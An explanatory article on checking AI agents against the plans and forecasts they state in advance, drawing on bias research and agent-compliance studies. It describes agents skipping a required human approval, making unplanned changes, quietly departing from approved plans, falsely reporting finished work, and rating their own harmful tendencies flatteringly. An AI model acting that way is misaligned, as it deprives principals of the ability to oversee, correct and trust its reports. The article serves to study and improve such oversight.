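# Scoring AI agents against the plans and forecasts they state in advance

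## What does an agent state in advance, and why ask before the work is done?

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps. Most agents in 2026 run on a large language model, which makes a plan, calls tools such as a web browser or a command line, reads the results and chooses the next action. A long-running agent does this for days or weeks with little supervision. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for, who decides whether it continues.

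The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes a scale of human supervision. At the closest level, a person approves every action. In between, a person approves only the critical ones, and at the loosest level, a person observes and may audit the work afterwards. Approving every action is hardly practical over two weeks of work. It can also miss problems because, as OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) pointed out, each step of a long run can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome that nobody would have approved. OpenAI's remedy was an automated monitor that reads the whole run and can pause it.

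A slower and simpler remedy is a check-in, a review in which the principal looks at the agent's work and decides whether and how it should continue. The principal can also ask what comes next. If the agent answers in writing, its answer is an advance statement, the plan and forecasts it records at one check-in for the period up to the next. At the following check-in, the principal compares the statement with what happened.

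### Plan and forecast

The plan in the advance statement covers what the agent intends to do. The forecast covers what the agent expects to happen as a result, with a probability or a range.

Take a firm that gives an agent two weeks to cut its cloud bill, the money it pays an outside provider for computing. The firm runs 40 jobs (programs that do its routine processing) on old rented servers. At the first check-in the agent files this plan:

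1. list the jobs;
2. move a test batch;
3. get the database team's approval;
4. move the rest;
5. switch off the old servers.

It also submits four forecasts for the end of the second week. The table lists each forecast with its result and a plausible place for the principal to look it up.

| Forecast | Probability | Source for the result | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bill falls by at least 8% | 70% | The provider's billing records | It fell by 6% |
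| No outage lasts over ten minutes | 95% | The firm's uptime log | There was no outage |
| All 40 jobs are on the new servers | 80% | The job scheduler | All 40 were |
| The agent's own spending is between $900 and $1,700 | 80% | The agent's payment account | It spent $1,500 |

The agent carried out steps 1, 2, 4 and 5. It skipped step 3 and changed a backup schedule that its plan didn't mention. The skipped step, the unplanned change and the shortfall in the savings are all deviations, meaning differences between what the agent stated in advance and what happened.

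An agent can carry out its plan and still get a forecast wrong, or depart from the plan and still get a forecast right. Here the agent took every listed step that could lower the bill, but the bill fell by less than the agent had thought likely. The agent may have overestimated what the move would save or been unlucky, or the new backup schedule may have used up some of the saving. The agent also moved the jobs without the database team's approval, yet its forecast of no long outage was correct. A principal who checked only the results would count three of the four forecasts as correct and never learn that the agent had bypassed the team, while one who checked only the steps would find four of five done and could miss the disappointing savings.

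The two parts can fail together. If the database team had known of a job that must not move during working hours, skipping the team's approval might have caused the outage that the agent thought very unlikely. But the principal can see such a connection only if the agent lists the steps and the expected results separately.

Researchers who test language models also need to separate the two. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) observe in *CivWorldBench* that benchmarks which score how well an agent plays a game mix its knowledge of the world with its planning and execution. In their main tests, they therefore ask models only for predictions about games of Freeciv, an open-source strategy game, and check the answers against the recorded course of play. In one task, they changed something in a saved game, such as a civilisation's treasury, and asked how the future would differ. Most of the eleven models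 did better than chance at predicting the direction of the effect but poorly at predicting its size. The cloud agent made the same kind of error when the bill fell by less than predicted, and the principal could not have noticed this from a plan alone.

### What makes an item checkable

A checkable item specifies an action or a quantity, a date, and the source from which the principal will read the result. A forecast also needs a probability or a range. An item such as "Improve cost efficiency where possible" is of no use at the next review because no result would count as failure.

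Even "the bill falls by at least 8%" is incomplete without a baseline. If the agent can choose the comparison period afterwards, it can pick an expensive week to show an 8% fall. The item should specify the baseline, for instance the two weeks before the agent started, and the day on which the principal will read the figure. The figure should come from a source the agent does not write, since an agent's own summary of its savings is part of the work under review.

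An agent that forecasts an 8% saving with 70% probability is telling its principal to expect a miss about three times in ten, so the principal can decide whether that is good enough before spending anything. An agent that gives an 80% range expects the true figure to fall inside it eight times in ten. If the agent only uses a word such as "likely", the two may later disagree about what it meant.

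Plans also need to be specific enough to check. "Get the database team's approval" can be checked because the team has either given it or not, but an agent could follow "consult colleagues as needed" without consulting anyone. The change to the backup schedule, which the plan didn't mention, counts as a deviation only if both sides read the plan as a complete list of the changes the agent will make to the firm's systems. No useful plan lists every file an agent will open, so the principal has to decide beforehand which kinds of action the plan must include.

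*ANTE* (Ge, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) applies a very strict version of these requirements to training coding agents. Before every action, the agent writes a one-sentence summary of the situation, a forecast, and a decision to trust the forecast or abstain. The forecast covers whether the check it is about to run will pass and whether the command will finish without an error. A fixed program then reads the actual result. The agent earns or loses reward for its trust only on steps where a check, such as a software test, has passed or failed. The summary brings no reward or penalty of its own in this stage because nothing checks it. Similarly, an agent's explanation of its reasons in an advance statement may help the principal understand the plan, but no one can mark it right or wrong in this way.

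### Why the statement has to come first

Suppose the agent had filed no plan or forecast and reported after two weeks that it had moved all 40 jobs without an outage and cut the bill by 6%. The report would be true and would read as a success, but the principal would not know that the agent had expected to cut the bill by 8%, or that it had meant to ask the database team. An agent that describes its goal only at the end can always present its result as the goal without lying. Scientists who pre-register a study, publicly recording its design and analysis before they see the data, guard against the same temptation.

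The principal also needs to be held to a standard set in advance. Without a recorded forecast, the principal judges a 6% cut by what they now believe was achievable, and that belief shifts once they see the result.

Psychologists call this shift hindsight bias. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003; first published in 1975) describes an experiment in which students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event with four possible outcomes. One such event was the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. A "Before" group read only the passage. Four "After" groups read the same passage plus a sentence that presented one of the outcomes as the true one. Each group got a different outcome, so three of the four received a false report. Everyone then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the facts in the passage.

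Fischhoff ran this design six times, with four different events, which made 24 comparisons. In all 24, the people who had read that an outcome occurred gave it a higher average probability than the Before group did, by a mean of 10.8 percentage points. In one run, the average probability given to a British victory was 33.8% in the Before group and 57.2% among people who had read that it happened. Students who read of a British victory also gave more weight to the remark that British officers had "learned caution only after sharp reverses" than students who read of a Gurkha victory. A reviewer reading an agent's logs after a failure is susceptible to the same effect, and may find warning signs that meant little at the time.

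Telling people to disregard the outcome did not help much. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened, but knowing the outcome still raised the probability they gave it by 9.2 points on average. In the study most relevant to check-ins, people estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao, just before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Two weeks to six months after the trips, they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events that had not. If a principal and an agent rely on memory, or on a summary written after the result, they may end up with a forecast that differs from the original.

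Estimates of the size of hindsight bias vary. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) pooled 122 studies and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17, which varied with people's familiarity with the task and the type of outcome information. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the 1975 work. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021 with 890 people and an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, but attempts by Pinto in 2024 and by Seda and colleagues in 2025 failed. Writing forecasts down is worthwhile even if the bias is small, because a dated record takes little effort and settles any dispute about what the agent expected, even between people with perfect memories.

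A written forecast is a weaker defence against outcome bias than against hindsight bias. Hindsight bias makes people misjudge how probable the result was, whereas someone with outcome bias may know the odds exactly and still think worse of a decision because it turned out badly. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, isolated this effect by stating the odds in the question. Twenty undergraduates rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct, with the opposite decision inexcusable). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died. Across all the matched cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher after a success, although many students said they had remembered their earlier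 rating and repeated it.

That sample is tiny, but the finding has held up. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version, and found a larger effect than the original study had. The effect appeared even among participants who said the outcome should not count.

Judging by results can be reasonable. Baron and Hershey grant that when a reviewer does not know what the decision maker knew, a bad outcome is some evidence of a bad decision, and stronger evidence if the decision maker has a motive to mislead. An advance statement gives the reviewer some of that missing information, because it records the agent's probabilities before the result. In the cloud example, the agent had stated a 5% chance of an outage, so if one occurred, the principal could ask whether 5% was a sensible estimate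 and an acceptable risk. But the people in these experiments were told the odds, and the outcome still swayed them. So it seems wise for a principal to write down, along with the forecasts, how they will be judged, for example how a single miss at 70% will affect the decision to continue. The participants were also reading short descriptions, not reviewing an agent's work, so the results are a guide to the direction of the error more than to its size at a real check-in.

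### What products and guidance asked for in late 2026

Plans, which are half of an advance statement, were already common in coding tools. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes a plan mode in which the agent reads files, runs commands to explore and writes a plan. The tool blocks edits until the user approves the plan, except in some terminal sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permissions. The user can also rewrite the plan in a text editor or send the agent back to planning. Plan mode is optional, and in recent versions terminal sessions normally start in an "auto" mode, where a second model reviews actions in the user's place.

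Grok Build, another coding agent, also lets the user approve the plan, comment on single lines or request changes, according to xAI's *Plan Mode*. This review takes place even if the user has set the agent to approve everything else automatically. Plan mode blocks the editing tools, but a shell command can still write to a file. Shape of AI's *Action plan*, a page in a library of design patterns, calls a plan "contractual" if work waits for the user's consent and "advisory" if the agent merely displays it while working. It lists Replit and Devin as examples of the contractual type. The page also advises designers to have the plan updated or explained whenever execution diverges from it, since silent deviation erodes trust.

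Official guidance from Singapore's IMDA went a little further. It recommends human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, suggests that people edit an agent's plan before execution in complex cases, and lists logging the plan among its sample controls. It also recommends that approval requests include useful information such as the action's risk or "a confidence score". Such a score is close to a forecast, but it is meant to inform the approver's decision, and the recommendation doesn't include checking later how often the agent's confidence proved right. In one of IMDA's case studies, Tencent's coding assistant CodeBuddy explains the command in plain language before a database backup and adds that the original database will not change. This is an easily checked prediction, but it has no probability or score attached.

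None of these product pages, nor IMDA's recommendations on approval, calls for forecasts that somebody later scores, but researchers do. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had an agent estimate, before work began on each of 100 software tasks, how likely an agent built on the same model was to succeed. The estimating agent could read the code but not run or change it. The researchers asked for estimates again during and after the work, and graded them all against the actual results. Each task took at most about 15 minutes, much shorter than a two-week assignment.

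Ge and colleagues built the scoring into training. A trusted forecast earns a fixed reward if it proves correct and a larger penalty if it proves wrong, with the ratio set by the accuracy the trainers want. At a target of 80%, the penalty would be four times the reward, so trusting a forecast would bring a net reward on average only if it was right more than 80% of the time. Over the training, the share of correct forecasts rose from 44% to 69%. The finished agent solved 57.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software repairs, 6.2 percentage points more than a matched agent trained without the forecasts. The gain came from the whole training method, which also used the forecasts to work out which steps deserved credit, so it does not show that asking a finished agent for forecasts would improve its work. The forecasts were also about the next command, which a program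 can check within moments, whereas a principal at a check-in would be asking about the next two weeks.

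## Do agents do what they say they will do?

Users of AI agents often complain that an agent departed from a plan they had approved. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. They used a language model to find reports of agents that had handled a task in a way the user did not expect, and counted 6,623 such failures of 23 kinds. In 763 of them (11.5%), the agent departed from the expected course of the work, such as a plan agreed with the user. The researchers paraphrased one complaint as "I approve the plan, then it quietly does something else." Only running on without making progress and ignoring an explicit instruction were more common.

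Complaints are a poor guide to how often this happens. The share of complaints about plans and instructions fell from 31.4% to 20.7% over the 18 months, perhaps because newer models follow instructions better. But a share can also fall because other complaints grow, and people tend to post about whatever annoys them most. When Mittal and colleagues showed 73 experienced users written examples of the failures, how often the users had met each kind was unrelated to its count on Reddit. A better estimate requires comparing plans with records of what agents did.

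### Turning a log into a score

The best record of what an agent did is a log that the software around it writes automatically, not the agent's own report. Another 679 of the Reddit complaints were about agents that gave a false account of their own actions, for example by claiming to have finished work they had not done. But two weeks of work may produce thousands of log entries, while the plan has five steps, so someone has to sort the entries into steps before comparing the two.

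Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, used fixed rules to sort agents' actions into the phases of a plan. The agents repaired software bugs, and the plan had four phases: navigate (find and read the relevant code), reproduce (write a test that fails because of the bug), patch (edit the code) and validate (test the repair). Opening a file counts as navigation. Writing or running a new test counts as reproduction if the agent has not yet edited the program, and as validation if it has. Running the project's existing tests counts as an extra, because the plan does not mention them. To check the rules, two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by hand without seeing the labels the rules had assigned. The three sets of labels agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.99, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

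Liu and colleagues compute three scores between 0 and 1 from the sorted actions and combine them. Phase compliance measures how many of the planned steps the agent carried out, order compliance measures how closely it followed the planned order, and phase fidelity falls when the agent takes kinds of action not in the plan.

Suppose the log of the cloud-bill agent from the previous section shows that it listed the jobs, moved the test batch, moved the rest, changed the backup schedule and switched off the old servers, in that order. The database team's approval, which was the third of the plan's five steps, is missing from the log, and the change to the backup schedule was not in the plan.

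| Score | Formula | Cloud agent |
|---|---|---|
| Phase compliance (PPC) | Planned steps that appear in the log ÷ steps in the plan | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| Order compliance (POC) | Length of the longest increasing subsequence of first appearances ÷ steps in the plan | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| Phase fidelity (PPF) | Steps in the plan ÷ all different steps in the plan or the log | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| Overall plan compliance (PC) | (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3) | 0.81 |

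The order score uses the position at which each planned step first appears in the log, listed in the order of the plan. For the cloud agent this gives 1, 2, nothing, 3 and 5, because the approval never appears and the backup change occupies position 4. The longest increasing subsequence is the longest series of these numbers that rises from left to right, leaving out any that break the rise. Here all four numbers rise, so the score is 4/5. The agent did nothing out of order, but a skipped step has no position in the log, so it lowers the order score as well as the phase score.

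One of the bug-fixing agents broke the order by writing a test before it read the code. Its four phases first appeared at positions 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest rising series, 1, 8, 10, includes three of the four phases, so the score is 3/4.

The overall score is the geometric mean of the three scores (the cube root of their product), so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. With an ordinary average, an agent could offset a zero with high scores on the other two.

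The agent received a fairly high overall score of 0.81 even though it bypassed the database team. The formula gives every step the same weight, so the agent would also have scored 0.81 if it had obtained the approval and skipped listing the jobs. If it had asked for approval only after switching off the old servers, when approval could no longer protect anyone, its score would have risen to 0.87. The score also depends on how finely the plan divides the work. If the agent had split the same work into ten steps and skipped only the approval, it would have scored 0.90. For unplanned actions, the formula counts the kinds of action and not their number or consequences, so changing the backup schedule fifty times would lower the score no more than changing it once.

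*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same team, treats some departures as more serious than others. The monitoring software blocks an agent that tries to submit a repair without validating it, but only advises one that spends a long time searching the code, since a difficult bug may need a long search. A principal could similarly name, before the work starts, the steps that the agent must not skip, and report on those separately. The cloud agent's report would then read "0.81, required approval missing", which would make the missing approval much harder to overlook.

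### Plans that someone else wrote

Liu and colleagues applied these measures to 21,120 runs. In each run, a language model tried to fix a real reported bug using SWE-agent, a program through which a model can read, edit and test code. Most of the bugs came from SWE-bench Verified. The researchers used four models and eight sets of instructions:

- the standard four-phase plan;
- no plan;
- the plan without reproduction;
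- the plan without validation;
- the plan with added runs of the project's existing tests;
- the plan with a summary of the changes at the end;
- the plan with patching moved before reproduction;
- the standard plan, repeated to the agent every five steps.

The agents wrote none of these plans, so the results show how well an agent follows somebody else's plan, as it would have to if the principal rewrote the agent's plan at a check-in. The models were well behind the leading ones by late 2026, so the differences between them are more informative than the exact scores.

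The table gives average scores from the runs with repeated reminders. Without the reminders, the models differed in much the same ways.

| Model | Phases, solved bugs | Order, solved bugs | Fidelity, solved bugs | Overall, solved bugs | Overall, unsolved bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
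| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.42 |

Devstral-small went through almost every phase in order, but it also ran the project's existing tests, which were not in the plan. This was a sensible precaution, but it lowered the model's fidelity score by a fifth. DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan, yet it often skipped phases or changed their order. The two models' overall scores are fairly close, so a principal who saw only those scores would miss that Devstral-small tends to add work and DeepSeek-V3 tends to omit it.

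Under the standard plan without reminders, Devstral-small (p = 0.00001) and DeepSeek-R1 (p = 0.032) followed the plan more closely in runs that fixed the bug than in runs that didn't. For DeepSeek-V3, the difference could be chance (p = 0.60). GPT-5 mini followed the plan more closely in the runs that failed, though this could also be chance (p = 0.285). It seems to have adjusted to the difficulty of the bug. When the bug report already explained where the fault was, it often skipped reproducing the bug and went straight to the repair. It followed the plan more closely on harder bugs, where failure was more likely anyway.

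For DeepSeek-R1, failure may partly explain low adherence, rather than the reverse. Under several of the altered plans, many of its runs ended early because it kept writing commands in a format the software could not read. A run that stops early cannot complete the plan, so it gets a low adherence score.

Comparing the same bugs with and without a plan gives stronger evidence that plans help. All four models solved fewer bugs without one. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini and large for DeepSeek-R1. But even without the standard plan, the agents still followed much of it. Most of Devstral-small's runs went through the four phases in the usual order, presumably because the model had learned this routine in training. A high adherence score may therefore mean only that the plan matches what the agent does by default. For the cloud agent, stopping to ask the database team is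 a better test of adherence than listing the jobs before moving them, which most agents would do anyway.

Agents did worse with an incomplete plan than with no plan. When the plan omitted reproduction, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini carried out that phase less consistently than they did without a plan, and they solved notably fewer bugs. GPT-5 mini also did much worse when the plan omitted validation, the phase in which it usually found and corrected its own bad repairs. DeepSeek-R1's results fell too, but its unreadable commands make them hard to interpret. A principal who approves a plan should check it for missing steps, because the agent may skip a step if the plan omits it.

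The standard plan also had drawbacks. Each model fixed between 4 and 16 bugs only when it had no plan, counting only bugs with consistent results in repeated runs under the standard plan. In the cases that Liu and colleagues examined, the instruction to reproduce the bug had led the model to write a faulty test, and the model then repeatedly failed to produce a repair that passed. A later section discusses how a principal should treat a justified departure from a plan.

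Agents sometimes ignored the order of steps in a plan. When the plan put patching before reproduction, Devstral-small still reproduced the bug first, and its order score on solved bugs was 0.75. The researchers take this as a sign that agents prefer an order that works. A model that had learned a single order and could not easily change it would behave the same way. DeepSeek-V3, which seldom reproduced bugs, often followed the new order, and its success rate hardly changed.

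Repeating the plan during a run was an easy way to improve results. As file contents, error messages and earlier reasoning accumulate, the plan becomes a smaller part of the text, and the model may give it less weight. With reminders every five steps, the success rates of all four models rose. DeepSeek-V3 also followed the plan more closely, while the other models' adherence stayed about the same.

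Agents also complied less with their plans on unfamiliar work. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment on 31 problems from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose problems the models were less likely to have seen in training. Plan compliance fell by 13% on average. The two DeepSeek models spent most of their effort searching and editing, and often did not reach validation. A principal should therefore be careful about relying on an agent's record from routine jobs when giving it a new kind of work.

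In their follow-up paper, Liu and colleagues again found that solved runs had higher compliance on average, this time with DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and MiniMax-M2.5. Fidelity sometimes fell in runs where a second model gave advice during the work, which the researchers attribute to useful additions such as extra testing. An agent would have had to leave out those tests to get a perfect score, which illustrates why their earlier paper advised against training agents simply to maximise compliance.

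### Plans that agents wrote themselves

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) examined how often DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B followed their own plans. Each model wrote a plan for a task and then worked on the task in the usual way, choosing one action at a time. It could see the plan but was not forced to follow it. The tasks came from four benchmarks: 134 household tasks in a simulated home (ALFWorld), 1,341 tasks on websites (Mind2Web), 204 more web tasks (WebArena) and the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified.

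To test whether an agent kept to its plan, a program removed any text that did not describe an action, then tried to match each remaining step to an action in the log. A run passed only if the program could match every step in the planned order, though the agent could take extra actions between steps. The cloud agent, which scored 0.81 on the earlier measure, would fail this test because of the missing approval, and the change to the backup schedule would not affect the result.

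The table shows the percentage of runs that passed. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest of the three models.

| Benchmark | All plans | Under 4 steps | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | Over 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27% | 53–92% | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Mind2Web | 28–45% | 62–73% | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% | 4–11% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25% | 33–48% | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% | 0–4% |
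| WebArena | 42–68% | 66–85% | 59–69% | 40–64% | 18–52% | 5–33% |

Results across all four benchmarks range from about 12% to 68%. The paper's abstract gives a range of 22–45%, but that covers only three of the benchmarks and omits Gemma's 12% on SWE-bench Verified. The WebArena figures are the least certain because they differ between the paper's text and its table.

Longer plans failed far more often, but this can happen even if an agent is equally reliable at every step. An agent that carries out each step in its proper place 80% of the time, whatever happened before, will complete a three-step plan correctly 51% of the time, a five-step plan 33% of the time and a nine-step plan 13% of the time. The Mind2Web results follow roughly this pattern. On ALFWorld, the pass rate fell faster. Each run was limited to 24 actions, so some agents may have run out of actions before finishing a long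 plan. Some of the groups of long plans were also very small.

For a two-week assignment with a plan of ten or more steps, a principal should expect at least one step to be missing or out of place. An agent would fail an all-or-nothing test in nearly every review, and the principal would learn little about which departures matter. It is more useful to score each step and list the required steps separately.

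Deciding whether an agent kept to its plan is also harder than it appears from the table. Two people independently judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and agreed on only 71 (kappa 0.35). The program agreed with each of them about as well (kappa 0.31 and 0.34). Liu and colleagues achieved 0.99 because their reviewers only had to sort single actions into broad phases, whereas these two had to decide whether a whole run matched a plan written in free prose.

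Reviewers can disagree about whether an agent followed its plan, as one of the example runs that Oota and colleagues print shows. The agent planned to put a pillow on the sofa and then find and fetch a second one. The log shows that it took the first pillow, issued a command to take the second, carried the first to the sofa, and then went back for the second. One reviewer might regard the early command as a harmless extra step, while another might say that the agent departed from the planned order. If the order matters to the principal, the plan should specify it, for instance with a rule that no job may move until the database team has replied.

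Oota and colleagues also tried enforcing the plans. Instead of leaving the model to follow its plan, a program controlled the sequence of the work. It did this in one of four ways:

- *Predefined:* the model writes a plan once and the program takes it through the steps without revision.
- *Sequential:* the model can revise the rest of the plan after each step.
- *Hierarchical:* the program divides the task into smaller goals and gives each to a separate worker.
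- *Search:* the model writes up to four plans, tries each from a fresh start, and a judge chooses the best attempt.

The next table shows how often DeepSeek-V4 completed its tasks.

| Benchmark | Plan in view, not enforced | Predefined plan, enforced | Best enforced method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 48% | 56% | 92% (search) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 36% | 37% | 44% (hierarchical) |
| WebArena | 47% | 37% | 58% (search) |
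| Mind2Web | 4% | 5% | 6% (search) |

The rises the paper emphasises, from 48% to 92% and from 36% to 44%, are real, but they do not come simply from making the agent follow its stated plan. Enforcing a single fixed plan helped a little on three benchmarks and did harm on WebArena, where the agent probably needed to react to what it found on the page. The large gain on ALFWorld came from search, which gives the agent several attempts. The extra attempts do not explain all of that gain, because search still scored 12 to 38 percentage points higher on ALFWorld than an ordinary agent that had no written plan but was given three attempts and the same judge.

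Enforcement did not guarantee completion either. With fixed plans on ALFWorld, the agents finished every step in only 54% to 73% of tasks, depending on the model, before reaching the action limit. For a principal, enforcement makes most sense for individual steps. The firm in the cloud example could withhold permission to move the remaining jobs until the database team approved, and let the agent adapt the rest of its plan.

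A plan that reads well may be only weak evidence that the work will succeed. In the same study, a language model graded ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3 without seeing how the runs turned out. The correlation between its grades and success ranged from −0.06 to +0.18, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A principal who knows the firm's systems might judge better than a general-purpose model.

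### Can an agent predict its own conduct?

No plan covers every situation, so a principal may want to know what the agent would do when something unexpected happens. For example, it might drop a correct conclusion because someone objected, or lie under pressure. The easiest way to find out is to ask the agent. This section examines whether agents can predict how they will behave. A later section covers the evidence on their forecasts of whether they will succeed, how long they will take and what the work will cost.

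In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models could predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations, including ones for discrimination, lying under pressure, misuse of tools and breaches of policy. They used nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and ran these three both with and without extended reasoning, giving twelve entries. They first measured how often each model behaved in a certain way in different situations. In one evaluation, for example, they counted how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, separately for each school or university subject. They then asked the model to predict those rates and calculated the correlation between its predictions and its behaviour.

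When the models had only a description of the situation, the average correlation was +0.04, which is close to useless. Some models did not predict the problem at all. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would abandon a correct answer 0% of the time in every subject, so its predictions could not show where it was most likely to do so. The correlation rose to +0.19 when the models saw their own measured record in other situations, and to +0.24 when they saw the exact test questions.

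When asked about themselves, the models seem to describe how AI assistants behave in general, so even the +0.24 correlation does not show self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar also asked the models the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". Those answers correlated with each model's own behaviour at +0.28, slightly higher than its answers about itself, though the difference could be chance. The average of what other models said about themselves correlated more strongly still, at +0.35. Each model's predictions about itself also fitted its own behaviour hardly better than they fitted the other models' behaviour (+0.27 against +0.25).

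Asking models about themselves did change their answers in one way, by making them more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate was harmful, models estimated their own rate at 15 percentage points below the rate for AI agents in general. The gap was 9 points when they saw the exact questions. So when an agent says it would never skip an approval, its principal should consider that the agent may be flattering itself, as well as that it may not know what it would do.

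The study did not detect any advantage for larger models. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the correlation between self-description and behaviour was only 0.02 higher for the leading models than for the smaller ones, though the margin of error was wide enough that a modest improvement is possible. Training did not solve the problem either. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour, and the models got better at predicting the behaviour in those records. But the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described their behaviour before training.

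These results apply only partly to a working agent. In the evaluations with long tasks, a model that saw the "exact questions" saw only the opening situation, and predicting a long chain of events from there is difficult for anyone. The models also had to predict average rates over many cases, whereas an agent at a check-in mostly states what it intends to do in one case.

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, studied intentions more directly and got a more encouraging result. They based their questions on psychology's theory of planned behaviour, in which a person's attitudes, sense of social pressure and sense of control shape an intention, and the intention predicts the action. Each question concerned a specific action in a specific setting, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game. The researchers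 questioned 11 models and then had them do one of four tasks, which measured risk-taking, sycophancy (here, going along with other people's wrong answers), honesty about confidence, and implicit bias. They ran each model under 54 combinations of settings and checked whether runs with stronger stated intentions or attitudes also showed more of the matching behaviour.

Agents often did what they said they would do when the questions and the task were in the same conversation. Across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, the average correlation between what they said and what they did was +0.40, not far below the +0.47 typical of studies with people. Including implicit bias lowered the average to +0.25, because models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias showed more of it. The Big Five personality questionnaire, which asks about broad traits such as agreeableness, predicted almost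 nothing about the agents' behavior. This is a further reason to make the items in a plan specific.

The researchers then put the questions and the task in separate conversations, so that the model could no longer see its earlier answers when it acted.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | +0.67 | +0.53 |
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | +0.22 | +0.12 |

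The link between the models' answers and their behaviour largely held for honesty, disappeared for sycophancy, and was weak throughout for risk-taking. Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, still showed a clear positive relation overall. For Qwen 235B, the correlation fell from +0.72 to −0.14. Giving the models a detailed character to play made their answers more consistent across conversations but did not restore the link with behaviour.

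The difference between the two conditions was mainly in behaviour. On sycophancy, the models described themselves similarly in both (a correlation of +0.59 between the two sets of answers), but their behaviour in one was unrelated to their behaviour in the other (−0.02). In a shared conversation, the model reads the questions and its own answers before it acts, and they can influence the action much as an instruction would. Kocielnik and colleagues call this context priming. On honesty, however, what a model said about its confidence was related to how it acted even in separate conversations, probably because training had shaped both.

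Priming also explains how the two studies can both be right. Blandfort and Pawar collected the predictions separately from the behaviour, so a model's prediction could not influence what it did. They asked whether a model can predict which situations bring out its worst behaviour, whereas Kocielnik and colleagues asked whether a model that has just stated an intention acts on it. A model can do the latter without being able to predict its own habits, just as it can follow an instruction.

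An advance statement is useful partly because it can influence the agent in this way, but it can do so only while the agent can read it. Over two weeks, an agent may start many new sessions, and its software may shorten or discard older text to make room. If the plan disappears, the agent is in the same position as the models in the separate conversations. None of these experiments lasted days, so this is an inference from short tasks, but it fits the finding that reminders every five steps helped coding agents. Copying the plan into each new session takes almost no effort.

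For situations that the plan does not cover, the agent's past conduct is a better guide than its promises, and another model can interpret that conduct. When Blandfort and Pawar gave a model's measured record to a different model, the second model's predictions correlated at +0.28 with the first model's behaviour, compared with +0.19 when the first model read its own record. To predict how the cloud agent will treat the next approval, a principal could give its earlier logs to another model.

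## What happened when scientists had to file their plans in advance?

Medical researchers have been filing plans on a large scale before starting their studies since the 2000s, and psychologists and economists since the 2010s. Other researchers have since compared thousands of these plans with the published studies. Their findings suggest what a principal can expect from an AI agent's advance statements, although a working agent differs from a study in several ways.

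### How pre-registration works

A researcher who pre-registers a study first writes down the hypothesis, the variables and how to measure them, the number of participants, the rules for excluding participants, and the statistical analysis. The researcher uploads this plan to a registry, a public website that records the date and locks the text, before collecting the data, or at least before looking at them. The published article links to the plan so that readers can compare the two. The researcher may still report unplanned analyses, but should label them as exploratory.

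ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry of medical trials, opened in 2000. In 2005, an international committee of medical editors made it a rule to consider a trial for publication only if it had been registered before it began. The American Economic Association opened a registry for economists in 2013. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) reports that ClinicalTrials.gov now has more than half a million entries, and that the Open Science Framework, which psychologists often use, has more than 100,000 public registrations. A stricter form of preregistration is the registered report, in which a journal reviews the plan before the researcher collects data and agrees to publish the findings whatever they are.

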